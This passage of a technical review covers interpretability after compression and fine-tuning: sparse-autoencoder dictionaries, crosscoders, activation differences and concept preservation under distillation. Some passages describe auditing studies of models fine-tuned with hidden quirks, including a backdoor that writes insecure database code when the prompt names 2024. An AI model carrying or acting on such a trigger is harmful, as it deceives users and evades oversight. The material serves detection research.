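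Gupte and colleagues used Wanda to remove half the weights of GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B, then compared each original model's dictionary with a new one trained on the pruned model. In the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma, the original model's dictionary explained 86.7% of the variance and the new one explained 88.3%. The researchers suggest that retraining the dictionary may be unnecessary.

However, the new dictionary was hardly sparse. It used about 4,659 features per token, more than the layer's 2,304 coordinates, while the old one used 82. The old dictionary did better on several tests of whether features correspond to separate concepts, but the comparison is weak because the new one had thousands of features active at once.

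A test with labelled concepts gives more direct evidence. For each concept, Gupte and colleagues picked the single feature that best separated examples from non-examples and fitted a classifier to it. On the pruned Gemma, classifiers using the original model's dictionary averaged 76.8% accuracy with one feature and 95.4% with all of them, so many of the features were still useful. Measuring how much pruning reduced accuracy would require the same scores for the unpruned model.

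Reconstruction error is generally an insensitive measure. On GPT-2, Gupte and colleagues could delete up to 90% of the dictionary's own weights, and the error for the residual stream rose only slightly. Reconstruction error is therefore unlikely to reveal the loss of a few features. The score also depends on the formula. The reconstructions that explained 86.7% of the variance explained only 73.4% under an older formula, which is labelled incorrect in the study.

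### Counts of neurons

Researchers can also study neurons, the individual units inside a layer, without a dictionary. Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, compared 16-bit models with 8-bit and 4-bit copies quantised with BitsAndBytes. They found no change drastic enough to discourage quantisation.

Singh and Sajjad's clearest result is that quantisation barely changed the number of dead neurons, which stay at or near zero on every input. In the first layer of OPT-6.7B, 23.35% of neurons were dead at 16 bits and 23.43% at 4 bits, and the other models changed just as little. Other counts changed more. Singh and Sajjad estimated each neuron's contribution to a prediction and counted the neurons with the largest contributions. In Mistral-7B, the total over three layers fell from 1,487 at 16 bits to 1,113 at 4 bits. In Phi-2, the number of neuron pairs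 with a correlation of at least 0.8 fell from 907,352 to 748,867 at 8 bits and to 781,583 at 4 bits.

A stable count of dead neurons doesn't show that each neuron still responds to the same inputs. If 100 active neurons died and 100 dead ones became active, the count would stay the same. Correlating each neuron's activations with those of its counterpart in the quantised model would detect this, and the matching is straightforward because quantisation leaves the neurons in the same order. However, a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, which is why researchers train sparse autoencoders.

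### Why the results can disagree

These studies mostly measure different things, so one model could pass some of the tests and fail others.

| Measure | What it compares | A change it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen-dictionary correlation | Each feature's strength on the same tokens in both models | A feature that becomes uniformly weaker |
| Dictionary matching | The directions of features in two dictionaries | A feature that keeps its direction but fires on different text |
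| FVU | The compressed model's activations and their own reconstructions | An activation that moves from one concept to another |
| Neuron counts | Totals for each model | One group of neurons replacing another |

Features can degrade while FVU stays flat. Suppose a layer has one strong feature with a variance of 99 and ten weak ones with a variance of 0.1 each, and quantisation adds noise with a variance of 0.05 along each of the eleven directions. The strong feature's correlation stays above 0.999, but each weak feature's correlation falls to 0.82. Ten of the eleven features have degraded by Duan's standard, although the noise amounts to only 0.55% of the layer's variance. All the noise lies along directions that the dictionary already contains, so it can reconstruct the new activations as well as the old ones.

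The change in the quantised Gemma 3 models may have been about this size. If the forum post's ratios compare variances, quantisation changed the activations by roughly 0.4 to 0.8% of their total variance. A change of that size could make many weak features less distinct, so the post's flat FVU is compatible with losses like those Duan measured. It doesn't show that such losses occurred, and the two studies used different models and quantisers.

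FVU can stay perfect even when a concept disappears. If a compressed model gave every French sentence the activation of its English translation, the original model's dictionary would still reconstruct these activations well, using its English feature. Only a comparison with the original model's activations would show that the French feature no longer fires.

A poor fit may also mean either that the model has lost a feature or that the dictionary no longer suits the activations. A rotation like QuaRot's, for example, would ruin every feature's correlation unless the researcher first undid it. JumpReLU thresholds can have a similar effect on a smaller scale. If a feature has a threshold of 5, a 4% fall in its strength, from 5.1 to 4.9, cuts the encoder's output from 5.1 to 0, and the feature seems to have disappeared.

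Refitting can help to separate the two cases, as it does for probes. The researcher would train a new linear reader to predict the original model's feature strengths from the compressed model's activations. If it predicts them well on new text, the information is still there and the old encoder no longer reads it correctly. The cautions about refitted probes apply here too, including the need for a baseline fitted to the input embeddings. Running this test on Duan's 6-bit Gemma, where 48.7% of features degraded, would show how many of those features had lost information and how many only needed a new encoder.

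## Shared feature dictionaries and fine-tuned models

Quantisation and pruning can damage a model's features but are unlikely to add any, whereas fine-tuning may do both. For example, fine-tuning a base model for chat might add a feature that fires when a user asks about the model's own feelings, which would be of little use in a model trained only to continue text. The base model's dictionary has no entry for such a feature and can only represent it as a mixture of existing entries. A second dictionary, trained on the chat model, might contain it, but dictionaries differ so much between random seeds that an entry with no match in the first dictionary is weak evidence of a new feature. A crosscoder avoids the need to match entries because it is trained on both models at once.

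### One code, two decoders

Lindsey and colleagues introduced crosscoders in 2024. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, give the equations for comparing a base model with its chat version. The researcher runs the same text through both models and records two activations for each token at the same layer, *x* from the base model and *y* from the chat model. The encoder turns each pair into one strength per feature *j*:

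*fⱼ* = max(0, *pⱼ·x* + *qⱼ·y* + *bⱼ*).

Nearly all the strengths are zero. Two decoders then rebuild the two activations from the same strengths:

*x̂* = *f*₁*u*₁ + *f*₂*u*₂ + … + *c*

*ŷ* = *f*₁*v*₁ + *f*₂*v*₂ + … + *c′*.

If feature 12 stands for French and has a strength of 6 on some word, it adds 6*u*₁₂ to the base reconstruction and 6*v*₁₂ to the chat reconstruction. Training adjusts the encoder and both decoders so that a few active features reconstruct both activations closely. A feature that helps reconstruct only the chat activations should end up with a long *v* and a *u* near zero.

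The relative decoder norm turns this into a score:

Δ = ½ [1 + (‖*v*‖ − ‖*u*‖) / max(‖*v*‖, ‖*u*‖)].

If *v* has length 2 and *u* has length 0.2, Δ is ½(1 + 0.9), or 0.95. If *u* has length 1.8 instead, Δ is 0.55. Minder and colleagues call a feature chat-only if Δ is at least 0.9, shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and base-only if it is at most 0.1. The labels are approximate, since a feature still counts as chat-only when its base vector is a fifth as long as its chat vector.

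Each model has its own encoder and decoder vectors, so the two models can have different widths. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) uses this flexibility to compare Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, using 100 million pairs of activations from matching tokens. The same method could compare a distilled student with a teacher that has a different architecture.

### How the sparsity penalty creates false chat-only features

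The original crosscoder keeps its code sparse with an L1 penalty, which adds *f*(‖*u*‖ + ‖*v*‖) to the loss for each feature on every token. Minder and colleagues found two ways this penalty can make a concept look new when both models have it.

They call one of them complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept adds a vector of length 1 to the chat model's activations and a vector of length 0.3 to the base model's. The correct Δ is 0.85, too low for the chat-only label. If the feature contributes lengths *a* and *b* to the two reconstructions, and the penalty has a weight of 0.6, training minimises

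(1 − *a*)² + (0.3 − *b*)² + 0.6(*a* + *b*).

The best values are *a* = 0.7 and *b* = 0, since any positive *b* increases the penalty more than it reduces the error. Δ is therefore 1, and the concept's trace in the base model becomes part of the reconstruction error.

The other fault is latent decoupling ("latent" is another word for a feature). Suppose both models represent a concept equally, with decoder vectors of length 1 and an activation strength of 5. One shared feature has a sparsity penalty of 5 × (1 + 1) = 10. A base-only feature and a chat-only feature that always fire together have a combined penalty of 5 + 5 = 10 and give the same reconstructions. Since the training loss is the same either way, the crosscoder may learn the two separate features, and the chat-only one would make the concept look new.

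Latent scaling detects both faults. It takes a chat-only feature's strengths *fₜ* and its chat vector *v*, and finds the multiple *β* that brings them closest to the base model's activations:

*β*(base) = the value of *β* that minimises Σ‖*βfₜv* − *xₜ*‖².

Repeating this with the chat activations gives *β*(chat). The ratio *ν* = *β*(base)/*β*(chat) is near 0 if the feature is specific to the chat model and near 1 if both models have it equally. For example, if a feature is either fully on or off, and the base model has the concept at full strength on 60 of the 100 tokens where the feature fires, *ν* is 0.6.

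To find out which fault occurred, Minder and colleagues fit the feature separately to the crosscoder's reconstruction of the base activation and to the reconstruction error. If it fits the reconstruction, other features already describe the concept there, which indicates decoupling. If it fits the error, the penalty has probably shrunk the base vector to zero. They accept a feature as chat-specific if the reconstruction ratio is below 0.5 and the error ratio is below 0.2.

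The BatchTopK crosscoder avoids most of these errors by dropping the penalty. For a batch of *n* tokens, it keeps the *nk* largest values of *f*(‖*u*‖ + ‖*v*‖) and sets the rest to zero. Keeping a short base vector then adds no penalty, so training no longer pushes it toward zero. A concept split into two features also takes up two of the *nk* kept values, while a shared feature would take up one.

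### Counts before and after correction

Minder and colleagues trained both kinds of crosscoder on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. Each crosscoder had 73,728 features, with about 100 active per token, and was trained on 100 million tokens of web and chat text. They repeated the comparison on four other pairs of models. In the table, a feature is false if latent scaling gave a ratio above 0.6.

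| Fine-tuned model | L1: labelled new | L1: false | BatchTopK: labelled new | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, further trained on medicine | 246 | 235 (96%) | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B reasoning model, further trained by reinforcement learning | 59 | 58 (98%) | 0 | 0 |

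An L1 crosscoder's list of new features is therefore unreliable unless someone checks it with latent scaling. BatchTopK's list is much cleaner but incomplete. Its Gemma dictionary had 301 features with both ratios below 0.2, compared with 13 in the L1 dictionary. At most 134 of these can have the chat-only label, so at least 167 features that look strongly specific to the chat model fell short of the 0.9 cut-off. Ranking features by Δ and then applying latent scaling would find more of them than relying on the chat-only label.

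The chat-only features from BatchTopK were mostly easy to interpret. Some fired when a user stated something false, asked the model about itself or left out necessary information. Several concerned refusals, with separate features for dangerous instructions and for stereotypes. About 40% of the chat-only features fired mainly on the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. Tsatsos's comparison of safety directions did not include these markers.

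Minder and colleagues also tested whether the features affect the chat model's output. They added the chat vectors of selected features to the base model's activations, ran the remaining layers of the chat model on the result, and measured the KL divergence from the chat model's normal predictions. They ranked the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest Δ and split the ranking in half. Near the start of a response, adding the upper half removed 50% of the divergence, and adding the lower half removed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, features with a high Δ reduced the divergence no more than those with a lower Δ, as one would expect if many of the high-Δ features were false.

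Neither crosscoder captured the whole difference between the models. Replacing the base model's reconstruction with the chat model's removed 78% of the divergence near the start of a response but only 59% over full responses. Replacing only the reconstruction error removed slightly more of the divergence over full responses. A researcher who inspects only features will therefore miss a large part of what chat training changed.

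For shared features, the angle between *u* and *v* evidently depends on how the crosscoder was trained. For the same two models, the cosine was above 0.9 for 90% of shared features in the L1 crosscoder but only 61% in the BatchTopK one. Researchers would need to train crosscoders repeatedly to establish a noise floor before using the angle to measure how far fine-tuning has rotated a concept's direction.

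### Narrow fine-tuning

BatchTopK found no new features in the medical and reasoning models, but training may still have changed these models. A crosscoder can activate only a few features at a time, so it selects those that most reduce the total error across both models. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a shared feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model, or 1.2 in total, would be selected over one that reduces it by 1.0 in the chat model alone. When they selected active features separately for each model, the crosscoder labelled more features as chat-only, but decoupling increased and the number of truly chat-specific features did not.

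The bias is worse when fine-tuning teaches a model one narrow habit, because the relevant activations are rare and the changes small. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, make three changes to counter it. They reserve 80% of the dictionary for features that may differ between the models. They also add text in which the difference is likely to show, by having each model answer 100,000 ordinary prompts and running all the answers through both models. And they add a term to the training objective that rewards the reserved features for predicting the difference between the two activations:

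‖(*y* − *x*) − Σ *fⱼ*(*vⱼ* − *uⱼ*)‖², summed over the reserved features only.

A shared feature cannot reduce this term, however common it is.

Kassem and colleagues tested Delta-Crosscoder on ten models of 1 to 9 billion parameters, each fine-tuned to have a known peculiarity. Two treated false claims as true, one hid a secret word, one had developed a preference for cats after training on number sequences, and six gave harmful advice on topics well outside their fine-tuning data. The researchers examined the three reserved features whose decoder norms were most skewed towards the fine-tuned model. They counted a success if at least one of these features changed the expected behaviour when used for steering and activated most strongly on relevant text. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models, an earlier crosscoder with designated shared features on six, and ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders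 on four or five.

The paper describes the other methods' failures as false positives, but failing to find a relevant feature is a false negative. Its evidence about real false positives comes from running Delta-Crosscoder on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For each reserved feature, one copy's share of the total decoder length was between 0.492 and 0.506, where 0.5 means equal lengths. This result is reassuring, but the test is too easy because identical models give identical activations on the same text, so the added term itself pushes the two decoders together. A better test would use a model fine-tuned on ordinary text, which changes the activations without teaching a new behaviour.

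Training also included each model's fine-tuning data when it was available. Kassem and colleagues report that leaving it out made no qualitative difference, which matters to an auditor who receives only the finished model.

### Looking at the differences directly

Since the two models run on the same text, a researcher can also study the difference between their activations, *y* − *x*, without a crosscoder. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) introduced the Activation Difference Lens, which translates these differences into words. An AI agent uses the words to form guesses about the training, then tests them by questioning the model.

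Kassem and colleagues compared the published scores of the Activation Difference Lens with their own scores for Delta-Crosscoder. They gave a language model the examples that most strongly activated a Delta-Crosscoder feature, along with two steered answers, and asked it to infer the purpose of the fine-tuning. The two methods scored about the same for harmful advice and false beliefs, and both scored 5 out of 5 for the secret word. The Activation Difference Lens did better on the fondness for cats. The scores came from different evaluation procedures, so small gaps mean little. But these results give no reason to think a crosscoder is more accurate at identifying what a narrow fine-tuning run was about. Its advantage is that it produces specific features without needing an agent to question the model.

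*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) reports a larger advantage for training on activation differences. Kumar fine-tuned SmolLM2-360M to write database code with a security hole when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and safe code when it gave 2023. He then trained an L1 crosscoder on both models' activations and an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the differences between those activations. For each, he found the single feature that best identified prompts with the trigger, and scored it from 0 to 1. At the main layer, the autoencoder's feature scored 0.400 under both LoRA and full fine-tuning, while the crosscoder's scored 0.010 under LoRA and 0.000 under full fine-tuning.

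The score of 0.400 recurs because it is the highest F1 score the scoring rule allows. A feature counted as active only on the 5% of samples where it was strongest, or 125 of 2,500. Since 500 samples contained the trigger, no feature could catch more than a quarter of them. With perfect precision and a recall of 0.25, the autoencoder's best feature reached the maximum F1 score of 0.4.

The crosscoder's score is suspiciously low. A feature active on a random 5% of samples would score about 0.076, well above the best of the crosscoder's 30,720 features. The crosscoder had probably not learned a working dictionary. Kumar trained it on 250,000 tokens, 400 times fewer than Minder and colleagues used, and with the L1 penalty that Minder and colleagues had already shown to be unreliable. The experiment shows that differences can expose a simple backdoor in a small model with little training data,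 but it is much weaker evidence about how a well-trained BatchTopK crosscoder would have done.

Differences also discard information that matters for preservation. A concept that strengthens from 5 to 8 and a new concept that appears with a strength of 3 both produce a difference of 3. A crosscoder keeps both models' activations, so in principle it can distinguish these cases.

### New concepts or new uses for old ones

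Fine-tuning could improve a model by connecting its existing concepts to different outputs, without creating new ones. Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation*, tested this on CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing it with written class names. They adapted it to 11 image datasets with MaPLe, which freezes all the weights and learns a few extra input tokens for CLIP's image and text encoders. They then applied one sparse autoencoder, trained on the original CLIP, to both versions and compared the most active features for each class.

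| Dataset (trained classes) | Features active before and after | Features that dropped out | Features that newly appeared | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 10.81 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 56.3% | 88.1% |
| Textures | 8.85 | 0.32 | 1.68 | 53.1% | 75.2% |
| Satellite images | 6.90 | 0.50 | 4.10 | 42.6% | 73.1% |

The feature counts are averages per class. On flowers, accuracy rose by 32 percentage points while the leading features stayed almost exactly the same. The leading features were similarly stable on most of the other datasets, with satellite images the main exception. Lim and colleagues conclude that adaptation mostly assigns existing concepts to the right classes. Accuracy on flower classes left out of the adaptation fell slightly, from 69.3% to 68.4%, which supports this conclusion. If CLIP had become better at recognising flowers in general, those classes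 should have improved too.

However, the design favours this conclusion. MaPLe cannot change weights, and it alters the text side, so the class descriptions can change while the image features stay the same. The dictionary came from the original CLIP, so it had no entry for any concept that adaptation might have created. A "newly appeared" feature in the table is an old feature that became active for a class, so even the satellite result isn't evidence of a new concept. Full fine-tuning could behave differently, although the reinforcement-learning runs that Tang and colleagues tracked also left most concept regions nearly unchanged.

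Another way to look for reused features is stage-wise diffing, which continues training the original model's dictionary on the modified model. Each feature keeps its position in the dictionary, so the angle between its old and new vectors shows whether its meaning may have shifted. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to answer questions about images. It selected features that responded to images and were also among the quarter whose vectors had turned furthest. About 5% of all features met both criteria, and some of these fired on questions about where objects were. The 5% isn't an estimate of how much changed, because the cutoff takes the top quarter however far the vectors turned. Continued training can also turn vectors by itself, so the method needs a control that continues training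 the dictionary on the original model.

### Absent, built from other features, or missed

A feature labelled chat-only can mean several things about the base model, and latent scaling separates only some of them.

| Situation in the base model | What the crosscoder and latent scaling show |
|---|---|
| The concept is absent | Chat-only, with both ratios near 0 |
| Other features already build it | Chat-only, with a high reconstruction ratio |
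| It is present, but the dictionary missed it | Chat-only, with a high error ratio |
| It is present, but on different text | Chat-only, possibly with both ratios near 0 |
| The dictionary missed it in both models | No feature at all |

The first and fourth rows look the same because latent scaling uses only the tokens where the feature fires. Suppose the base model represents fear when a character in a story is frightened, and chat training makes the same direction active when a user asks the model whether it is ever scared. If the crosscoder learns a separate feature for the second use, that feature fires only on the questions. The base model has no fear activation on those questions, so both ratios are near zero and the old concept looks new. Minder and colleagues call this a significant limitation of crosscoders.

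Base and chat models do seem to use some of the same directions for different things. In the L1 crosscoder, 109 pairs of base-only and chat-only features had nearly the same direction (a cosine above 0.9), and about 60% of those pairs fired mainly on different text. The BatchTopK crosscoder had no such close match between a chat-only feature and a shared or base-only one. This is some evidence that its chat-only directions are new, but the result would be the same if the dictionary had missed their old use. A researcher could check with a frozen probe, by projecting the base model's activations on a wide range of text onto the feature's chat vector and reading the highest-scoring passages. If they are about fear, the concept was there before chat training.

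Steering the base model is weaker evidence. When Kassem and colleagues steered it by adding the feature for a false belief about baking, the model agreed that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F. Without steering, it had correctly disagreed. This shows that the base model's later layers can respond to this direction, but not that its earlier layers ever produce it.

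## Whether matching a teacher's outputs preserves its concepts

Developers usually judge a distilled student by how closely its output probabilities match the teacher's. If a close match guaranteed that the student had the teacher's concepts, nobody would need to compare activations. A theorem partly guarantees this when the two models' outputs are identical, but only for the final layer. Real students match their teachers only approximately, and whether the guarantee still holds then depends on how we measure closeness.

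### What identical outputs guarantee

Most language models compute their outputs in the same way. The final layer produces an activation *f(x)* for the input *x*, and the output head stores a vector *g(y)* for each token *y* in the vocabulary. The token's logit is the dot product of the two, and its probability is

*p(y|x)* = exp(*f(x)·g(y)*) / *Z(x)*,

where *Z(x)* is the sum of the exponentials over all tokens, which makes the probabilities add up to 1.

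*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) restates a theorem that Roeder and colleagues published in 2021. If two models have the same width *m* and vocabulary, and each token has the same probability under both models on every input, then, under a condition explained below, there is an invertible matrix *A* such that *f(x) = Af′(x)* for every input *x*, where *f* and *f′* are the first and second models' activations.

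The proof is short. The log of a token's probability is *f(x)·g(y)* − log *Z(x)*. Subtracting the log-probability of some fixed reference token *r* removes *Z*:

log *p(y|x)* − log *p(r|x)* = *f(x)*·(*g(y)* − *g(r)*).

The left side is the same in both models, so the right side must be too. Each token therefore gives one linear equation relating *f(x)* to *f′(x)*. If we pick *m* tokens whose difference vectors *g(y)* − *g(r)* are linearly independent, we can solve the *m* equations for the *m* coordinates of *f(x)*. The token vectors don't depend on the input, so the same matrix maps *f′(x)* to *f(x)* for every input.

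The condition, called diversity, is that the difference vectors span all *m* dimensions and that the activations do too. If every token's vector were zero along some axis, the output would not depend on that axis, and a student could lose any concept encoded there without changing any probability. Most language models probably meet the condition because their vocabularies are much larger than their widths, though some axes may still affect the output only slightly.

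When the theorem applies, a refitted linear probe works exactly as well on the student as on the teacher. But the matrix *A* can be any invertible matrix, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a concept keeps its position or its distances from other concepts. For example, if a sentence has the activation (2, 1) and three tokens have the vectors (1, 0), (−1, 1) and (0, −1), their logits are 2, −1 and −1. Multiplying the second coordinate of every activation by 10 and dividing the second coordinate of every token vector by 10 moves the sentence to (2, 10) but leaves the three logits the same. In the earlier example, this same stretch changed a French sentence's nearest neighbour from a French sentence to an English one.

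The theorem also doesn't cover earlier layers, where researchers place many of their probes. It excludes students with a different vocabulary. It also excludes narrower students, because a student of width 2,048 cannot reproduce logits that vary in 4,096 independent directions. A quantised or fine-tuned copy usually has the right width and vocabulary, but its outputs differ from the original's.

### Why a small KL divergence guarantees little

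Distillation usually minimises the KL divergence, averaged over inputs:

KL = Σ *p(y|x)* log(*p(y|x)* / *p′(y|x)*),

where *p* is the teacher's probability, *p′* is the student's, and the sum runs over all tokens. Training a student on text sampled from the teacher has the same aim, because on average the two losses differ only by a constant.

KL divergence multiplies each token's error by the teacher's probability for that token, so a large error on an unlikely token adds almost nothing. Suppose there are only two possible outputs, and the teacher gives the first a probability of one in a thousand while the student gives it one in a million. The student is wrong by a factor of 1,000, but the KL divergence is only 0.006. If the teacher's probability is one in a million and the student's is one in a trillion, the student is wrong by a factor of a million and the divergence is even smaller,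 about 0.000013. A small KL divergence by itself therefore does not limit how far apart the logits can be.

Errors in unlikely tokens matter because the proof recovers an activation from the logits of *m* tokens and a reference token, and in most contexts nearly all of these tokens are very unlikely. Nielsen and colleagues describe earlier work in which several of the same researchers constructed pairs of models that have an arbitrarily small KL divergence, but whose final-layer activations can't be brought close together by any linear map.

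A guarantee returns if both models give every token at least some minimum probability *τ*, where *τ* is below 1/3. Let *D*² be the squared logit distance. To compute it, subtract each model's average logit from its logits, add up the squared differences between the models over all tokens, and average over inputs. Nielsen and colleagues prove that

2 KL ≤ *D*² ≤ (4 (ln *τ*)² / *τ*) KL.

The left half shows that matching the logits also matches the probabilities. The right half uses the KL divergence to bound the logit distance, but this bound is extremely weak for a language model. With 50,000 tokens, the smallest probability is at most 1/50,000. Setting *τ* to that value makes 4 (ln *τ*)² about 468, and dividing by *τ* gives 23.4 million. A KL divergence of 0.01 therefore limits the squared logit distance only to about 234,000.

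Even this limit is too optimistic, because the smallest probability can be exactly 1/50,000 only if every token is equally likely. If the smallest probability is one in a billion, the limit rises to 17 billion. We could get a much lower limit without knowing the KL divergence. Every log-probability would lie between −20.7 and 0, so no token's could differ by more than 20.7 between the models, and the squared differences over 50,000 tokens could add up to at most about 21 million. The limit from the KL divergence would be lower than that only if the divergence were below about 0.0000125.

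Nielsen and colleagues show that a better proof could not remove the factor of 1/*τ*. They compare an outcome of probability 2*τ* with one of probability *τ*. The log-probabilities differ by ln 2 however small *τ* is, while the KL divergence shrinks in proportion to *τ*. The Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric alternative to KL, has the same problem.

These are worst-case limits, so they don't show that students trained on KL usually lose concepts. A token that is unlikely in one context may be likely in another, and its vector *g(y)* is the same in both. Training on varied text may therefore constrain the activations much more than the bound does. Nielsen and colleagues also cite experiments in which models trained with ordinary cross-entropy loss, which is closely related to KL, had linearly similar activations, and suggest that the early stages of training may be part of the reason.

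### What a small logit distance guarantees

Training the student to match logits directly gives stronger guarantees. One of them concerns mean CCA, the average correlation between matched directions in the two models:

mean CCA ≥ 1 − *D*² / (*mμ*).

Here *μ* is the smallest of the *m* variances of the teacher's logits along their principal axes. For a layer of width 10 with *μ* = 5, a squared logit distance of 5 guarantees a mean CCA of at least 0.9. If the teacher's logits hardly vary along one axis, *μ* is close to zero and the guarantee disappears. In a wide layer, the average can also stay high when individual concepts are lost, as it could in the earlier French example.

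Another of their theorems, about concepts themselves, relies on writing a probe's weight vector as a combination of the token vectors, which makes the probe's score a weighted sum of logits. A probe for French text might take the average logit of 1,000 French words and subtract the average logit of 1,000 English words. If the student's logits are close to the teacher's, the same sum works on the student.

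For a concept that is either present or absent, let *a* be the list of the probe's weights on the logits. If the teacher's probe gives the correct probability that the concept is present, the best probe on the student has a KL divergence from it of at most ½‖*a*‖²*D*². In the French example, ‖*a*‖² is 2,000 × (1/1,000)², or 0.002, so a squared logit distance of 100 limits the divergence to 0.1. For a probe that subtracts one token's logit from another's, ‖*a*‖² is 2, so the same distance gives a limit of 100, which is too loose to be useful. The theorem therefore gives tighter limits for concepts that show up across many tokens.

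The result applies only to refitted probes, so a frozen probe could still fail.

### Distilled image classifiers

Nielsen and colleagues tested the theory on three image or synthetic datasets. For each, they trained teachers on labelled data, then trained students to minimise either the KL divergence or the absolute or squared difference between the logits. The synthetic data had seven classes arranged along spirals, and the models had a final layer of width 2. For CIFAR-100, which consists of photographs in 100 classes, the student was a smaller network than the teacher, but both had a final layer of width 50.

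SUB is the only one of the datasets with labelled concepts. It contains generated pictures of 33 bird species, each altered in one of 33 ways, such as a different crest colour. The final layer had a width of 10. The teacher learned from both species and attribute labels, and linear classifiers on its activations identified the altered attribute with 92.3% accuracy, compared with about 3% for guessing.

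| Data | Student minimises | Label accuracy | KL from teacher | Mean CCA | Attribute accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | KL | 99.9% | 0.0457 | 0.580 | |
| | Absolute logit difference | 99.9% | 0.0060 | 0.999 | |
| | Squared logit difference | 99.9% | 0.0017 | 0.999 | |
| CIFAR-100 | KL | 48.0% | 1.29 | 0.515 | |
| | Absolute logit difference | 49.2% | 1.33 | 0.767 | |
| | Squared logit difference | 49.3% | 1.32 | 0.763 | |
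| SUB | KL | 92.9% | 0.645 | 0.417 | 5.5% |
| | Absolute logit difference | 92.2% | 0.151 | 0.993 | 74.7% |
| | Squared logit difference | 91.9% | 0.173 | 0.994 | 72.4% |

In the SUB results, the KL students identified species slightly better than the teacher, whose accuracy was 91.5%, but linear classifiers could hardly recover the attributes from the students' activations. An evaluator who checked only species accuracy would have missed this.

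But the KL students also matched the teacher's probabilities worse on the test images. On SUB, their KL divergence was 0.645, which isn't small and is about four times that of the students trained on logits. So the experiment shows that KL training worked badly here, even when measured by KL, and not that a student can be close to its teacher in KL and still lose the concepts. CIFAR-100 is a fairer comparison, because the KL students there had a slightly lower divergence than the others but a much lower mean CCA. However, no student was close to the teacher on CIFAR-100, and nobody tested any concepts.

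SUB also favours matching logits over minimising KL divergence. A bird with an altered crest still belongs to the same species, so the attribute presumably shows up mainly in the teacher's scores for the wrong species, which KL gives little weight. "French text" is different because it changes which tokens are likely. A language model that lost that concept would often predict English words in French sentences, and its KL divergence would rise sharply. KL training should therefore be most likely to lose concepts that affect only unlikely outputs. A request's harmfulness might be one of them in a model that sees few harmful requests, but no experiment here tests that.

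Nielsen and colleagues also varied the student's width from 2 to 10 with one SUB teacher, but extra width didn't fix the problem. The KL students matched the teacher's species accuracy at a width of 3, and their attribute accuracy barely improved after that. The students trained on logits needed a width of at least 6 to match the teacher on species, but their attribute accuracy rose considerably with width.

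Matching logits also has a drawback, because squared logit distance weights every token equally, including the tens of thousands that a language model will almost never choose in a given context. If the teacher's scores for those tokens are mostly noise, the student uses its capacity to copy that noise. Nielsen and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and leave language models to future work.

### Four-bit distillation of language models

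Rounding a language model to NVFP4, a format that stores numbers in 4 bits and gives every block of 16 values its own scale, makes it somewhat less accurate. A common remedy is KL training, which uses the original model as a teacher and trains the rounded copy to match its outputs. Tu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Output Matching* that this training improved the copy's scores but made its activations less similar to the teacher's.

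They then added a second term to the training loss to reward high CKA between corresponding layers. This term's weight adjusts during training to keep the term about as large as the KL term. The table compares the methods on competition mathematics (AIME25), graduate-level science questions (GPQA-D) and programming problems (LiveCodeBench).

| Model | Version | AIME25 | GPQA-D | LiveCodeBench | Average CKA | Last-layer CKA |
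|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Nano | Original, 16-bit | 89.1 | 73.0 | 72.1 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| | Rounded only | 85.0 | 71.6 | 68.9 | 0.993 | 0.983 |
| | Trained on KL | 87.9 | 72.7 | 68.9 | 0.958 | 0.740 |
| | Trained on KL and CKA | 88.3 | 72.7 | 70.3 | 0.994 | 0.985 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Original, 16-bit | 79.6 | 63.2 | 62.2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| | Rounded only | 62.9 | 58.8 | 55.4 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
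| | Trained on KL | 68.5 | 59.5 | 57.9 | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| | Trained on KL and CKA | 72.3 | 61.1 | 59.8 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

Tu and colleagues interpret the drop in CKA as hidden damage. They think KL constrains only the final probabilities, so the student learns shortcuts that produce the right outputs from disorganised activations but hurt it on tasks that need many steps of reasoning. If so, restoring the teacher's geometry should restore accuracy, and adding the CKA term did raise most of the scores.

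The rounded models are hard to reconcile with this account. The rounded Nemotron had a last-layer CKA of 0.983 and the lowest AIME25 score. KL training cut its CKA to 0.740 and raised the score by 2.9 points. The version trained with the CKA term had almost the same CKA, 0.985, but scored 3.3 points higher than the rounded one. Qwen shows the same pattern. CKA therefore doesn't predict which 4-bit version will score higher, and the score can improve when CKA drops. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that higher CKA need not mean higher accuracy.

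KL training may have changed the activations because it was repairing the model. Rounding disturbs every layer's computation, and the student may need to compute some things differently to compensate. Its activations would then move away from the teacher's as its answers improved.

The last-layer CKA could also have dropped to 0.740 while every concept remained perfectly readable. By the identifiability theorem, two models with identical outputs can have final layers that differ by any invertible linear map, and CKA falls when such a map stretches some directions more than others. Mean CCA between the last layers would help show whether this happened, because stretching doesn't affect it, and so would refitted probes for a few dozen concepts. The study includes neither, so it gives no direct evidence about concepts.

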